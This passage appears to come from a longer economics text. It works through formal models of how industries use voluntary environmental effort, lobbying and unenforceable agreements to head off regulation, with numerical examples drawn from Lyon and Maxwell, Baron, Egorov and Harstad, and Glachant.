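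The suggestion goes further than their model, in which the industry chooses its effort only once. Because effort cannot be reversed, an industry that volunteered early has already paid for part of what it needs later. Suppose it volunteered 0.167 when ρ was 0.15, and ρ then rises to 0.20, so that advocates require 0.25. The increase costs another 0.035, less than the 0.044 the industry can expect to lose from a campaign, so it adds the effort. An industry starting from nothing at ρ = 0.20 would have to pay 0.0625 to avoid an expected cost of 0.05, and would do nothing. If ρ keeps rising in steps, to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, the industry that started early finds it worthwhile to add more each time. An industry that foresaw the whole climb might refuse to start. The quiet period in the middle is therefore a safer prediction for industries that first meet the threat at different stages. Lyon and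 Maxwell also propose comparing places, such as American states, where the same issue has developed at different speeds, which suits a one-time choice better.

Their more general explanation for the climate pledges of 2004 is that companies unsure whether advocates will campaign, or whether a law would pass, may volunteer more than they would under a more certain threat, even with the administration firmly opposed. The pledges do not confirm the theory, because companies had other reasons to make them. Lyon and Maxwell mention influencing future rules and raising rivals' costs. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* observes that public voluntary agreements are not uncommon where regulatory threats are weak, and concludes that preemption cannot be the only motive.

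### What happens when the law gets stricter

Lyon and Maxwell keep the threatened law at M = 0.5, the level that is best for society. Letting M vary in their formulas is an extension of their paper, and it gives a simpler answer than varying the probability does. The industry volunteers as long as

M ≤ k / [ρ(1 − √ρ)].

With ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the limit is about 0.34. The advocates stay out of politics if the law would require 0.10 or less, because they could not expect to recover the cost of organizing.

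| Strictness of the law M | Effort needed to keep advocates out | Most the industry will volunteer | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.071 | Nothing, and no campaign follows |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.141 | Volunteers 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.212 | Volunteers 0.20 |
| 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.240 | Volunteers 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.283 | Nothing, and advocates campaign |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.354 | Nothing, and advocates campaign |

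Each additional unit of strictness raises the advocates' demand by a full unit, because they compare what they have with what the law would give them. It raises what the industry is willing to do by only √ρ, or 0.71 of a unit, because the law may fail. Whatever the initial gap, the advocates therefore eventually demand more than the industry will do. Beyond that point, making the law stricter never brings voluntary effort back, though making it more likely can.

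The more likely a law is to pass, the stricter it can be before the industry stops volunteering. At ρ = 0.8 the industry volunteers up to a strictness of about 0.59, and at ρ = 0.95 up to about 2.1, which is more than four times the best level for society. If the law is certain to pass, the industry volunteers however strict it is.

In this example everyone can gain from a milder threat. The threat of a law requiring 0.34 leads the industry to volunteer 0.24, which advocates prefer to the 0.2 they can expect from campaigning for a law requiring 0.5. The industry's expected cost falls from 0.125 to 0.058, and the net benefit to society, after the cost of any campaign, rises from 0.075 to 0.182. But nobody has a reason to keep the threat mild. Once advocates have paid to campaign, the regulator does best by proposing 0.5, and the industry knows it. A threat of 0.34 is believable only if something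 else holds the law to that level, such as a limit on the regulator's legal powers or a majority that will vote for no more.

The calculation also holds ρ fixed while M changes. Legislators may be more willing to pass a mild bill, which would raise ρ as M fell. That would not bring back the gap, because with k = 0.05 and a law requiring 0.33 or less, the industry volunteers at every probability high enough for advocates to consider a campaign.

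### When the industry does not know its opponents' costs

So far, the industry has known exactly what it costs advocates to organize. Lyon and Maxwell drop that assumption and let the cost be average (K), low or high, with the low and high costs equally likely and equally far from K. Moving probability from K to the low and high costs therefore makes the industry less certain without changing the average cost, a change economists call a mean-preserving spread.

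Under these assumptions the industry has only four levels of effort worth considering. It can do nothing, or volunteer just enough to deter a group with high, average or low organizing costs from campaigning. Any level in between costs more than the one below it without changing what any group would do. Deterring the low-cost group deters every group, so it removes the risk of a campaign.

Lyon and Maxwell ran two sets of simulations with ρ = 0.9 and possible costs 0.05 above and below the average, which was 0.17 in one set and 0.05 in the other. The table gives the industry's best choice in each simulation and its expected cost. Lyon and Maxwell round effort up to the next hundredth, so the table instead gives exact values calculated from their formulas.

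| Average organizing cost K | Chance that the group's cost is low (the chance that it is high is the same) | Industry volunteers | Industry's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.5% | 0.311 | 0.097 |
| 0.17 | 17% | 0.311 | 0.120 |
| 0.17 | 33.5% | 0.367 | 0.134 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.444 | 0.198 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.444 | 0.206 |
| 0.05 | 33.5% | 0.389 | 0.210 |

The same increase in uncertainty raises voluntary effort when the average cost of organizing is high and lowers it when that cost is low. With an average cost of 0.17, the industry raises its effort from 0.311 to 0.367 once there is a serious chance of facing a low-cost group, because the higher level keeps out even that group. With an average cost of 0.05, a low-cost group pays nothing to organize, and only the full effort of 0.5 would keep it out. That much effort would cost the industry 0.25, more than the 0.225 it expects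 to lose by doing nothing. The industry instead cuts its effort to 0.389, which keeps out only a high-cost group, because effort brings a smaller expected benefit as the low-cost group becomes more likely.

Lyon and Maxwell prove that keeping out every possible group is always worthwhile for the industry if the gap between the average and the low cost, divided by the average, is less than ρ times the chance of a low-cost group. With an average of 0.17, the gap divided by the average is 0.05/0.17, or 0.29. At the widest uncertainty, ρ times the chance of a low-cost group is 0.9 × 0.335, or 0.30, so the condition just holds. With an average of 0.05, the gap divided by the average is 1, and the condition fails however wide the uncertainty. The condition is harder to meet when ρ is small, but keeping out every group can be worthwhile even where it fails. For example, if ρ is 0.15, the average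 cost is 0.06, the other two costs lie 0.005 above and below it, and all three are equally likely, the industry does best to volunteer 0.133, which keeps out every group. It would volunteer only 0.10 if it knew that the cost was 0.06.

In some of these cases, volunteering and doing nothing cost the industry almost the same. Lyon and Maxwell remark that lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 in the simulations with K = 0.05 would lead the industry to volunteer nothing, but this result comes from their rounding. Without rounding, at the widest uncertainty, an effort of 0.375 costs the industry 0.199 on average and doing nothing costs 0.200, so a slightly different estimate of any of the numbers could change the choice.

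Uncertainty also explains how a campaign for a law can follow voluntary effort, which cannot happen in the example with known costs. In the last row of the table, the industry volunteers 0.389 and still faces a campaign two times in three. Because the law usually passes, the industry's average effort is about 0.455, slightly more than the 0.444 it volunteers when it is sure of its opponents' costs. Suijs and Wielhouwer describe a similar sequence in American financial disclosure. In the early 1990s, companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities under a threat from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. The disclosures remained insufficient, and more regulation followed in 1996.

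Advocacy groups might use uncertainty deliberately. Lyon and Maxwell reason that a group should keep firms guessing if they think it unlikely to act, and should be predictable if it is likely to act. A group with many causes, such as the Sierra Club, cannot campaign on most of them, so it should claim to care about all of them equally. A group with a narrow focus, such as the National Audubon Society, should make its intentions plain. Lyon and Maxwell leave this idea for further study, and their simulations support it only partly, because the effect on voluntary effort appears only when uncertainty is wide.

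### Whether threats should be strong and credible

Lyon and Maxwell set out to test advice from two sources. In a 2002 survey, Anna Alberini and Kathleen Segerson concluded that voluntary approaches can meet environmental goals effectively and efficiently when they rest on "a strong and credible regulatory threat" and on reliable monitoring. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) said in its 2003 report *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* that many voluntary approaches would perform better if there were a real threat that governments would use other instruments when industry missed its targets. The OECD also judged that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was often questionable and that they were generally inefficient.

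Whether a stronger threat brings more voluntary effort depends on what makes it stronger. A stricter law brings more effort up to a limit and then ends it, unless passage is certain. Lower organizing costs have the same effect when lobbying is free for both sides. Making a law more likely ends voluntary effort only in the middle range of probabilities, and effort returns when passage is nearly certain. In the running example, raising the chance of a law from 10 to 17 percent brings more effort from the industry. At 50 percent the industry stops volunteering, and at 90 percent it volunteers more than twice as much as at 17 percent. A government that can make a law more likely, but not close to certain, may get more effort by keeping the threat small.

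A nearly certain law may bring less voluntary effort in practice than in the formulas, which assume a single industry and perfect enforcement. Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that makes a substantial effort before a law reveals that it can comply cheaply, and may become a target for strict enforcement if the law passes. A firm that blends in with its industry keeps its chance of lenient treatment. Firms with low costs therefore have a reason to hold back, and that reason grows stronger as the law becomes more likely.

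Firms also have to agree on who makes the effort. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model of financial disclosure, the less it costs to impose regulation, the more information firms must disclose to investors to prevent it. When regulation is cheap enough, firms can prevent it only if one discloses more than the other. Each would prefer to disclose less, so they may fail to agree. Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told accountants in 2007 that regulation of hedge funds was coming, and that the only question was whether it would come from the government or the funds themselves. The funds did not disclose enough to prevent government regulation, and the United States and the European Union both passed laws. A probable law was not enough to make these funds act, but the example does not show whether they failed to coordinate or preferred to wait.

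In laboratory experiments on water pollution, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, found that results depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate. This agrees with the theory that the size of the threat matters, and with the concern about coordination. The finding does not cover threats that may never be carried out, which cause the gap in Lyon and Maxwell's model. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that governments seeking cleaner technology should in some contexts regulate with a probability between zero and one, so certainty need not be the best policy even where it is possible.

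The OECD's advice is sounder than a general call for strong threats because it ties the threat to a target. Later OECD guidance gives an example from New South Wales, Australia, where from 1999 polluters paid license fees based on their emissions. A polluter could promise to reach a lower level within three years and pay the lower fee immediately. If it missed the target, it had to repay the difference with interest. Nobody had to organize a campaign or win a vote to collect the money, so the penalty was close to certain, and it was limited in size. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, industry is most willing to act under those conditions, although the early fee reduction also gave polluters a direct incentive.

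A target also helps at the intermediate probabilities where the industry would otherwise do nothing. If the government could promise at ρ = 0.5 to support a law only if the industry did less than 0.3, the industry would do 0.3. The industry has to believe that the law may come if it misses the target and will not come if it meets the target. The government would find it harder to guarantee the second outcome in a legislature that any advocate can approach, because the remaining 0.2 is still worth campaigning for.

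## When paying to block the law is cheaper than voluntary effort

In the running example, the industry has no influence over the law's chance of passing. Real industries hire lobbyists, and an industry with effective lobbyists may find it cheaper to block a law than to satisfy the people who want one.

Self-regulation and lobbying are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other less useful to a firm, and complements if it makes the other more worthwhile. When lobbying gets cheaper, firms self-regulate less if the two are substitutes and more if they are complements. A firm that does both could fit either description, just as people who keep both butter and margarine may still buy less butter when margarine gets cheaper.

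### What lobbying costs and what it buys

In Maxwell and colleagues' influence game, firms gain from voluntary effort partly by avoiding the cost of lobbying. But lobbying lowers the chance of a law, which makes it cheaper for firms to do nothing and face a campaign. It also weakens the advocates, who will settle for less voluntary effort when a campaign is less likely to succeed.

This extension of the running example is not from Lyon and Maxwell. With ρ = 0.8 and k = 0.05, the industry volunteers effort of 0.4375 at a cost of 0.191, because waiting for the law would cost 0.200. Suppose that, if advocates campaign, the industry can pay 0.02 for lobbying that cuts the law's chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.3. The advocates know this and cannot lobby back.

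Fighting the law now costs the industry an average of 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.095, about half of what it was spending on voluntary effort. A voluntary effort of 0.333 would still prevent the campaign, since the advocates expect to win only three times in ten, but it would cost 0.111. So the industry does nothing until the advocates campaign, and then it lobbies. The advocates get 0.15 on average and pay 0.05 to organize, which leaves them 0.10 instead of 0.4375. After the costs of the campaign and the lobbying, society's average net benefit is 0.005, compared with 0.246 when the industry volunteered.

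The table shows what happens when the same 0.02 buys more or less influence.

| Chance of passage if the industry lobbies | Industry's cost if it fights | Effort needed to keep advocates out | Cost of that effort | What happens | Advocates' expected gain, net of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (lobbying has no effect) | 0.200, without lobbying | 0.4375 | 0.191 | Industry volunteers 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
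| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.40 | 0.160 | Advocates campaign, industry lobbies | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.111 | Advocates campaign, industry lobbies | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.058 | 0.167 | 0.028 | Industry volunteers 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.10 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The industry lobbies only in the middle rows. When lobbying could cut the law's chance of passing to 0.15, a small voluntary effort of 0.167 is enough to keep advocates from organizing, so the industry doesn't need to lobby. When lobbying could cut that chance to 0.10 or less, advocates could not recover the cost of organizing, so there is no campaign, lobbying or voluntary effort.

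Low spending on lobbying can therefore mean either that an industry could easily block a law or that lobbying would be useless, as in the top row. Voluntary effort helps to distinguish these cases, but only if an observer knows roughly what the law would have required. Effort of 0.167 is close to a requirement of 0.2 but far below one of 0.5. The number of activist campaigns is similarly hard to interpret. In the model in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, a stronger threat from activists leads to fewer campaigns, because more firms regulate themselves in advance.

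The illustration assumes that the industry pays its lobbyists only when a campaign begins. Many companies keep lobbyists on retainer, and then the 0.02 would appear in every row where lobbying works. That would still be small next to the 0.25 that the law would cost. *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?* (De Bettignies and Robinson, 2015) cites an estimate that lobbying for earmarks (funds that legislators direct to particular recipients) returns about $10 for every $1 spent, and puts General Motors' lobbying at around $10 million a year. Both figures suggest that influence can be cheap, though neither shows what it costs to stop a law.

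### How the price of lobbying changes the choice

If lobbying that cuts the law's chance to 0.3 costs 0.05 instead of 0.02, a fight costs the industry 0.125 in total. Keeping advocates out still takes an effort of 0.333, which costs 0.111, so the industry volunteers. It lobbies when the price of lobbying is below about 0.036, because a fight is then cheaper than volunteering, but just above that price it volunteers to avoid the cost of lobbying.

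A further rise in the price of lobbying can lead the industry to lobby again. At a price of 0.08, an industry that had already volunteered 0.333 would lose only another 0.139 from the law. Lobbying would save it half of that, 0.069, which is less than the price. The advocates would see that the industry would not lobby and that the law still had a 0.8 chance of passing, so they would campaign. To keep the advocates from campaigning, the industry would have to volunteer 0.4375, which would cost it 0.191. Volunteering nothing and lobbying costs 0.155, so the industry lobbies.

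Being able to lobby can also lead an industry to volunteer effort when it otherwise would not. With ρ = 0.5 and no lobbying, the industry volunteers nothing and advocates campaign. If it could pay 0.02 to cut the chance to 0.15, it would volunteer 0.167 and avoid the campaign. Cheap, effective lobbying reduces voluntary effort at ρ = 0.8 and increases it at ρ = 0.5, so whether lobbying and voluntary effort are substitutes or complements depends on the threat.

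Free-riding is probably a bigger obstacle to voluntary effort than to lobbying. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programs headed off demands for regulation only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. A single company can hire a lobbyist without waiting for its competitors, although it also has some reason to let them pay for the lobbying.

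### When resistance depends on what firms would lose

The illustration assumes that lobbying works. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell link a law's chance of passing to what it would cost the industry. Their regulator can propose a pollution tax, at a fixed cost to itself. Firms differ in efficiency, and any firm can install technology that removes its pollution. Under a tax, the most efficient firms install it, others pay the tax, and the least efficient close. The industry's total loss under the tax is Δ, and the tax passes with probability P(Δ), which falls as Δ rises.

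The regulator wants the best result for society, and without opposition it would set the tax equal to the harm that a firm's pollution does. But a lower tax provokes less resistance. If G(τ) is society's gain from a tax of τ, compared with what happens if the tax fails, the regulator maximizes P(Δ) × G(τ) and chooses the tax at which

P · G′(τ) = −P′ · Δ′ · G(τ).

The left side is the value of a slightly higher tax if it passes, and the right side is the loss from making it slightly less likely to pass. Because the right side is positive, the regulator stops raising the tax at a point where a higher one would still do more good if it passed.

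In the running example, suppose the chance of passage equals 1 minus twice the industry's loss. Under a law requiring 0.5, the industry would lose 0.25, so the law would pass half the time and bring an average net benefit of 0.125. A law requiring 0.32 would pass about 80 percent of the time and bring an average net benefit of 0.173. The regulator would therefore propose the milder law. Part of the industry's influence would then be its effect on the proposal, which a count of lobbying expenses would miss.

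This resistance also makes preemption harder. If ρ stayed at 0.5, a voluntary effort of 0.4 would be just enough to keep advocates from campaigning for a law requiring 0.5. But an industry that has already done 0.4 would lose only another 0.09 from the law, so it resists less, and the law's chance of passing rises to 0.82. The advocates campaign, because their average gain of 0.082 exceeds their organizing cost of 0.05. Lyon and Maxwell accordingly show that preemption is possible if the chance of passage responds only weakly to firms' losses and the cost of proposing the tax is high enough, though they add that it can also occur under other conditions. Voluntary effort varies with the cost of proposing the tax much as it varies with the organizing cost in their later work.

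This contradicts Maxwell and colleagues' finding that voluntary effort makes firms fight the law harder. The results differ because policymakers in the influence game require control beyond what firms have already done. In the tax model, a firm that has installed the technology already meets the rule and pays no tax, so it has little reason to fight the law.

The Clinton administration's 1993 energy tax shows both kinds of influence. Lobbyists began planning its defeat in December 1992, a month before Clinton took office. Jerry Jasinowski, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, helped organize 1,400 lobbies into the American Energy Alliance. They won so many exemptions that by June the across-the-board tax was full of loopholes. The administration withdrew it anyway, so weakening a proposal does not always save it.

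In the tax model, a regulator whose tax fails may offer firms a subsidy for adopting the technology. Lyon and Maxwell think this describes the voluntary climate programs that followed the failed energy tax. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies technical advice and free publicity, and Johnson & Johnson joined several programs mainly for such benefits. None of the current and former EPA officials they interviewed said a regulatory threat was important to creating such programs. A company that joins a voluntary program after its industry has defeated a law may therefore be benefiting from successful lobbying.

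Firms also make no voluntary effort when they expect the regulator to offer a subsidy instead of proposing a tax, and simply wait for the subsidy. Lyon and Maxwell warn that governments that offer subsidies may discourage voluntary action that would have been better for society than the subsidy program.

### Satisfying the legislator whose vote decides

Lyon and Maxwell represent a legislature by a single probability. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, instead models pivotal legislators, the members whose votes decide whether a bill passes. Their preferences determine a gridlock interval, the range of policies that no coalition large enough to pass a bill can agree to change. A firm whose conduct falls in that range faces no threat from the legislature.

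Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 votes, and each legislator has a preferred level of effort for the industry. Ranked from least to most strict, the first 40 want 0.15 or less, the 41st wants 0.20, and the 60th wants 0.30. A bill to raise effort needs the 41st member's vote, since only 59 members are stricter. A bill to lower it needs the 60th member's vote. Any level between 0.20 and 0.30 therefore stays as it is, because fewer than 60 members would vote to move it in either direction.

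An industry that does nothing is well outside this range, and it may end up with a much stricter law than the pivotal legislator wants. Suppose the member who controls the agenda, and so decides which bill reaches a vote, wants 0.50. The pivotal legislator prefers 0.20, but if the only alternative is zero, she will accept anything up to 0.40, because 0.40 and zero are equally far from 0.20. The agenda-setter proposes 0.40, and the industry pays 0.16. If the industry had volunteered 0.10, she would have accepted at most 0.30, and the industry would have paid 0.09. If it had volunteered 0.20, she would have accepted no increase, and it would have paid only 0.04. In Baron's theory, the firm likewise self-regulates to the boundary of the gridlock interval, which leaves the agenda-setter with no power over it.

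Partial effort helps the industry here because each unit it volunteers reduces the law it would otherwise face by one unit. In the running example, partial effort that failed to prevent a campaign was wasted money. Another difference is that the industry has to satisfy one legislator in the middle, no matter how much more the law's strongest supporters want or how cheaply they can organize.

Lobbying lowers the voluntary effort needed to block a law. If the industry persuades the pivotal legislator to oppose anything above 0.15, it can volunteer 0.15 instead of 0.20 and save 0.0175, so it will lobby if lobbying costs less than that. The industry then does both, but the two are substitutes because lobbying replaces part of the voluntary effort. The activists in Baron's model respond by alerting the pivotal legislators' constituents to the issue. This makes the legislators more expensive to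 persuade, so the firm lobbies less and self-regulates more. In the example, raising the price of the pivotal legislator's support from 0.01 to 0.02 brings effort back to 0.20.

This gives advocates something to do besides making a law more likely or stricter. They can concentrate on the few legislators whose votes decide the outcome, and they gain even if no bill reaches the floor. But the result depends on knowing who those legislators are, and on legislators counting voluntary effort as if it were policy. They have less reason to do that if the firm can reverse the effort.

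### Activists who go around the legislature

An industry that has blocked a law may still face a boycott. Baron calls contests between activists and firms outside government "private politics". In his model, a firm self-regulates more when a campaign would cost the activist little, and it may self-regulate beyond the boundary of the gridlock interval to prevent a campaign. In the example, a boycott threat might push the industry from 0.20 to 0.25, a level the legislature would neither require nor undo.

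Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study boycotts and regulation together. They start with a firm that can regulate itself at any time and a regulator that can impose a rule at any time. Neither step can be reversed. Both prefer self-regulation to a public rule because it avoids inspections and paperwork, but the firm would most like to do nothing.

Neither can follow a predictable plan. If the regulator were sure to act soon, the firm would act first. If the firm were sure to act first, the regulator would hold off, and the firm would no longer need to act. In equilibrium each acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other willing to wait. Let r be the rate at which both discount the future, s the regulator's yearly benefit from self-regulation, and q the yearly cost to the regulator of running a public rule. Let c be the firm's yearly cost of self-regulation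 and e the extra cost of a public rule (k in the original). The rates are then

self-regulation: r(s − q)/q  public regulation: r·c/e.

With r = 5 percent, s = 1, q = 0.2, c = 1 and e = 0.5, the firm regulates itself at a rate of 20 percent a year and the regulator acts at 10 percent a year, so the game ends in self-regulation two times in three. If running a rule becomes more expensive, so that q = 0.5, the firm's rate falls to 5 percent while the regulator's stays at 10 percent, and the game ends in self-regulation one time in three.

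When regulation costs more to administer, a public rule becomes the more likely outcome. The firm delays because it knows the regulator is reluctant, and the regulator eventually loses patience. The average wait for either kind of regulation rises from about three years to almost seven. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, expensive campaigns also reduce voluntary effort, but they prevent a law because the industry can commit itself before its opponents move. An industry that cannot count on moving first should be less confident that a reluctant regulator will leave it alone. If a rule costs more to administer than it is worth, the regulator never acts and the reversal does not occur.

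When no regulator is active, a boycott makes a firm more likely to regulate itself. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility, and sales at some German Shell stations fell by as much as 40 percent. Shell dropped the plan after two months. When a regulator is active, a boycott makes public regulation more likely but doesn't change how often the firm regulates itself. Activists boycotted Nestlé for years over its marketing of infant formula. According to Egorov and Harstad's 2013 draft, the company made minor concessions and then went back on them, and governments eventually intervened. India effectively banned the promotion of infant formula in 2003.

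Egorov and Harstad (2017) conclude that private politics benefits activists and harms firms when no regulator is active, and that the reverse holds when one is. Their models do not include lobbying, but the comparison is relevant to it. A firm that could pay to remove the regulator would avoid a public rule but lose an advantage. The prospect that the firm might regulate itself would no longer hold off a regulator, and would instead encourage activists to boycott. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* describes activists as insensitive to money, which makes them hard to buy off. It concludes that activism may raise social welfare when an industry has captured its regulator, even though activists know less than the regulator and their campaigns are wasteful.

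### Lobbying for a bad rule and profiting from good conduct

In the models so far, firms use lobbying and self-regulation to escape the same law. In De Bettignies and Robinson's model, a firm lobbies for a lax law because that makes good conduct worth more to it. The government, which is similar to the legislator in Glachant's model of voluntary agreements, sets a ceiling on pollution and gives weight g to political contributions and 1 − g to the net benefit to society. Some workers care about society as well as their pay, and w measures how much.

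Such a worker will accept less pay to work for a firm that pollutes less than the law allows. If she turns the job down, the firm will hire somebody who pollutes up to the ceiling. The laxer the ceiling, the more harm her refusal would do, and the more pay she will give up to prevent it. Each dollar of net benefit that a laxer ceiling would destroy is therefore worth w to the firm in lower wages. To get that ceiling, the firm must pay the government (1 − g)/g in contributions. Lobbying for a bad rule in order to beat it pays when w exceeds (1 − g)/g, which is the same as

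g > 1/(1 + w).

For example, suppose a firm that pollutes an amount a earns 2a − a² before wages and contributions, and the pollution costs the public a. The best level for society is 0.5, and the most profitable is 1. With w = 0.5, the threshold for g is 0.67. At g = 0.75, a firm that can hire only self-interested workers pays 0.047 in contributions for a ceiling of 0.875 and pollutes up to it. A firm that can hire a socially responsible worker pays 0.083 for a ceiling of 1, which does not restrict it, and pollutes 0.833. The second firm pollutes slightly less than the first but spends considerably more on lobbying. Lobbying and good conduct are complements here, because each makes the other more profitable.

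Whether socially responsible workers benefit society depends on how easily firms can buy influence. Below the threshold, these workers make no difference. Just above it, they make things worse, because the firm lobbies much more but behaves only slightly better. When the government cares about little except contributions, the firm would have obtained a bad rule anyway, so society gains from its better conduct.

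The argument depends on workers accepting lower pay to work for a cleaner employer. De Bettignies and Robinson cite a study by Nyborg and Zhang in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid workers 38 percent less than firms with a poor one, or about 24 percent less after adjusting for industry and workforce makeup. They also cite Richter's finding that about 28 percent of the companies in a widely used social responsibility database also lobby, and that companies doing both have higher market values relative to their assets than companies doing only one. That pattern fits their model, but it would also appear if large, successful companies did more of both, or if firms behaved as Baron describes.

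A company lobbying against a rule that it already meets or has publicly endorsed would be stronger evidence. The consultancy SustainAbility reported in 2005 that BP had signed a business leaders' letter on climate change to the British prime minister, and that others later alleged it had lobbied in the United States against a proposal for compulsory limits on carbon dioxide emissions. This resembles the firm in de Bettignies and Robinson's model, although BP may just have wanted different rules in the two countries.

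## Voluntary agreements that nobody can enforce

Nobody could have taken BP to court for lobbying against limits of the kind it had endorsed in a letter. Most voluntary agreements between governments and industry are also legally unenforceable, as are AI companies' safety pledges. In Europe and Japan, regulators usually negotiate these agreements with an industry. The European Commission, for example, negotiated with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. American agencies more often set the goals themselves and invite companies to sign up. The EPA listed 62 such programs in June 2008.

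The industry in the running example could not reverse its effort, so advocates could rely on it. A voluntary agreement is only a promise of future effort. If the firm breaks it, the regulator can do little except ask for the law that the agreement was meant to replace. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, asks how much a firm will do under such an agreement and whether the law would be better for society.

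### The law a firm can buy

Glachant's model has a regulator who wants the best result for society, a polluting firm, and a legislator who writes the law. Effort B costs the firm B²/2 and benefits society by B, so the best level of effort is 1. Halving every amount of effort and money converts the figures to the scale of the running example, where the best level is 0.5.

The legislator cares about social welfare and about campaign contributions, which help at the next election. If the law requires effort L and the firm contributes x, the legislator's payoff is

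λ·W(L) + (1 − λ)·x,

where W(L) = L − L²/2 is the net benefit to society. The welfare weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A legislator with a low λ is easy to lobby.

Without a contribution, the legislator would require the best level, 1. To get a milder law, the firm has to make up for what the legislator loses by passing it. The net benefit falls short of its maximum by (1 − L)²/2, so the smallest contribution that will do is

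x(L) = [λ/(1 − λ)] · (1 − L)²/2.

The firm chooses the law that minimizes its compliance cost plus its contribution, L²/2 + x(L). At the minimum, one more unit of strictness adds as much to the cost of complying as it takes off the contribution:

L = [λ/(1 − λ)] · (1 − L), which gives L = λ.

The law therefore requires an effort of λ. The firm contributes λ(1 − λ)/2 to the legislator and spends λ²/2 on compliance, for a total of λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the law requires half the best level of effort, and the firm pays 0.125 to the legislator and 0.125 to comply.

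The best law would cost the firm 0.5, so a total of λ/2 equals the firm's expected cost if that law had a probability λ of passing. A legislator with a welfare weight of 0.5 therefore costs the firm as much as an even chance of the best law. Society does better with the legislator, because a mild law that is certain to pass is worth more than a chance of a strict one.

### How strict a promise the firm will keep

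If someone could enforce the agreement, the firm would accept any target that cost it no more than λ/2, that is, any B up to √λ. The regulator would accept anything stricter than the law, λ. Some target suits both whenever λ is below 1, because √λ is then larger than λ. At λ = 0.5 the range runs from 0.5 to 0.71, and two equally strong negotiators would settle at about 0.60. Both sides gain because the firm puts the money it would have spent on the legislator into effort instead.

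But nobody can enforce the agreement. A firm that breaks its promise faces the law, and the contribution needed to soften it, only later. The discount factor δ measures how much it cares about a later cost. The firm keeps its promise if

B²/2 ≤ δ·λ/2, which is the same as B ≤ √(δλ).

The promise is stricter than the law when δ exceeds λ, because √(δλ) is then greater than λ. The table shows the results for a fairly patient firm, with δ = 0.9.

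| Welfare weight λ | Effort the law requires | Contribution | Firm's total cost under the law | Strictest promise it will keep | Society's net benefit from the law | Society's net benefit from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.020 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.255 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.446 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.450 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

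Easy lobbying reduces the firm's effort under the agreement because it makes the penalty for breaking a promise smaller. A firm facing a legislator with λ = 0.1 will keep a promise of only 0.30, less than half of what it would do at λ = 0.5. But the law weakens even faster, and at λ = 0.1 the promise is three times as strict as the law. Under that law, nine-tenths of the firm's spending would go to the legislator and the rest to reducing pollution. The promise can be stricter because the firm will put nearly the whole sum into effort if that saves it the contribution, and its first units of effort cost little.

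Promises benefit society most when legislators are fairly easy to lobby, but not extremely so. The gain over the law is 0.105 at λ = 0.02, peaks at about 0.16 near λ = 0.13, and falls to zero at λ = 0.9. Glachant calls this an inverse-U relationship. A higher λ makes the law stricter, which leaves less for an agreement to improve on. But a stricter law is also a harsher penalty, which allows a stricter promise. This second effect is stronger when λ is very low. The penalty matters more to a patient firm, so the peak moves to a higher λ as δ rises. At δ = 0.5, the peak is at about λ = 0.09.

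His draft also claims that if agreements were enforceable, society's gain over the law would grow steadily as λ fell and legislators became easier to lobby. This cannot hold down to a λ of zero, where the firm would face no law, pay no contribution and agree to nothing, so society would gain nothing. With equally strong negotiators, the gain peaks at a λ of about 0.13.

### Signing in order to delay

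In Glachant's model, a firm gains by signing a voluntary agreement even if it has no intention of complying. If it refuses to sign, the law comes now and costs it λ/2. If it signs and then does nothing, the same law comes later and costs it only δλ/2 in present terms. Signing therefore saves the firm (1 − δ)·λ/2, which is positive for any δ below 1. The firm will sign any target, including the best level of 1, so the regulator cannot infer from its signature what it will do.

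The value of δ depends on how long the law would take as well as on the firm's patience. Suppose a firm discounts future costs at 10 percent a year and faces a legislator with λ = 0.5. If the law would follow one year after a broken promise, δ is 0.91 and the firm will keep a promise of 0.67. If the regulator needs five years to notice the failure and get the law passed, δ is 0.62 and the firm will keep a promise of 0.56, only slightly more than the 0.5 the law would require. With a ten-year delay, δ is 0.39 and the law is stricter than any promise the firm would keep. The regulator can therefore trust a promise least when the legislature is slow, which is also when a firm that only wants to delay gains most.

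Concern for its reputation could also lead a firm to keep its promises. In *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, a firm may go back to making green products because it wants consumers to think well of it. Consumers cannot check whether a product is green, so the agreement is useful mainly for its monitoring procedures. Glachant leaves out reputation. A firm that sells to the public under its own name would probably keep stricter promises than his formula predicts, if someone reports whether it keeps them.

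### When the regulator does not know how patient the firm is

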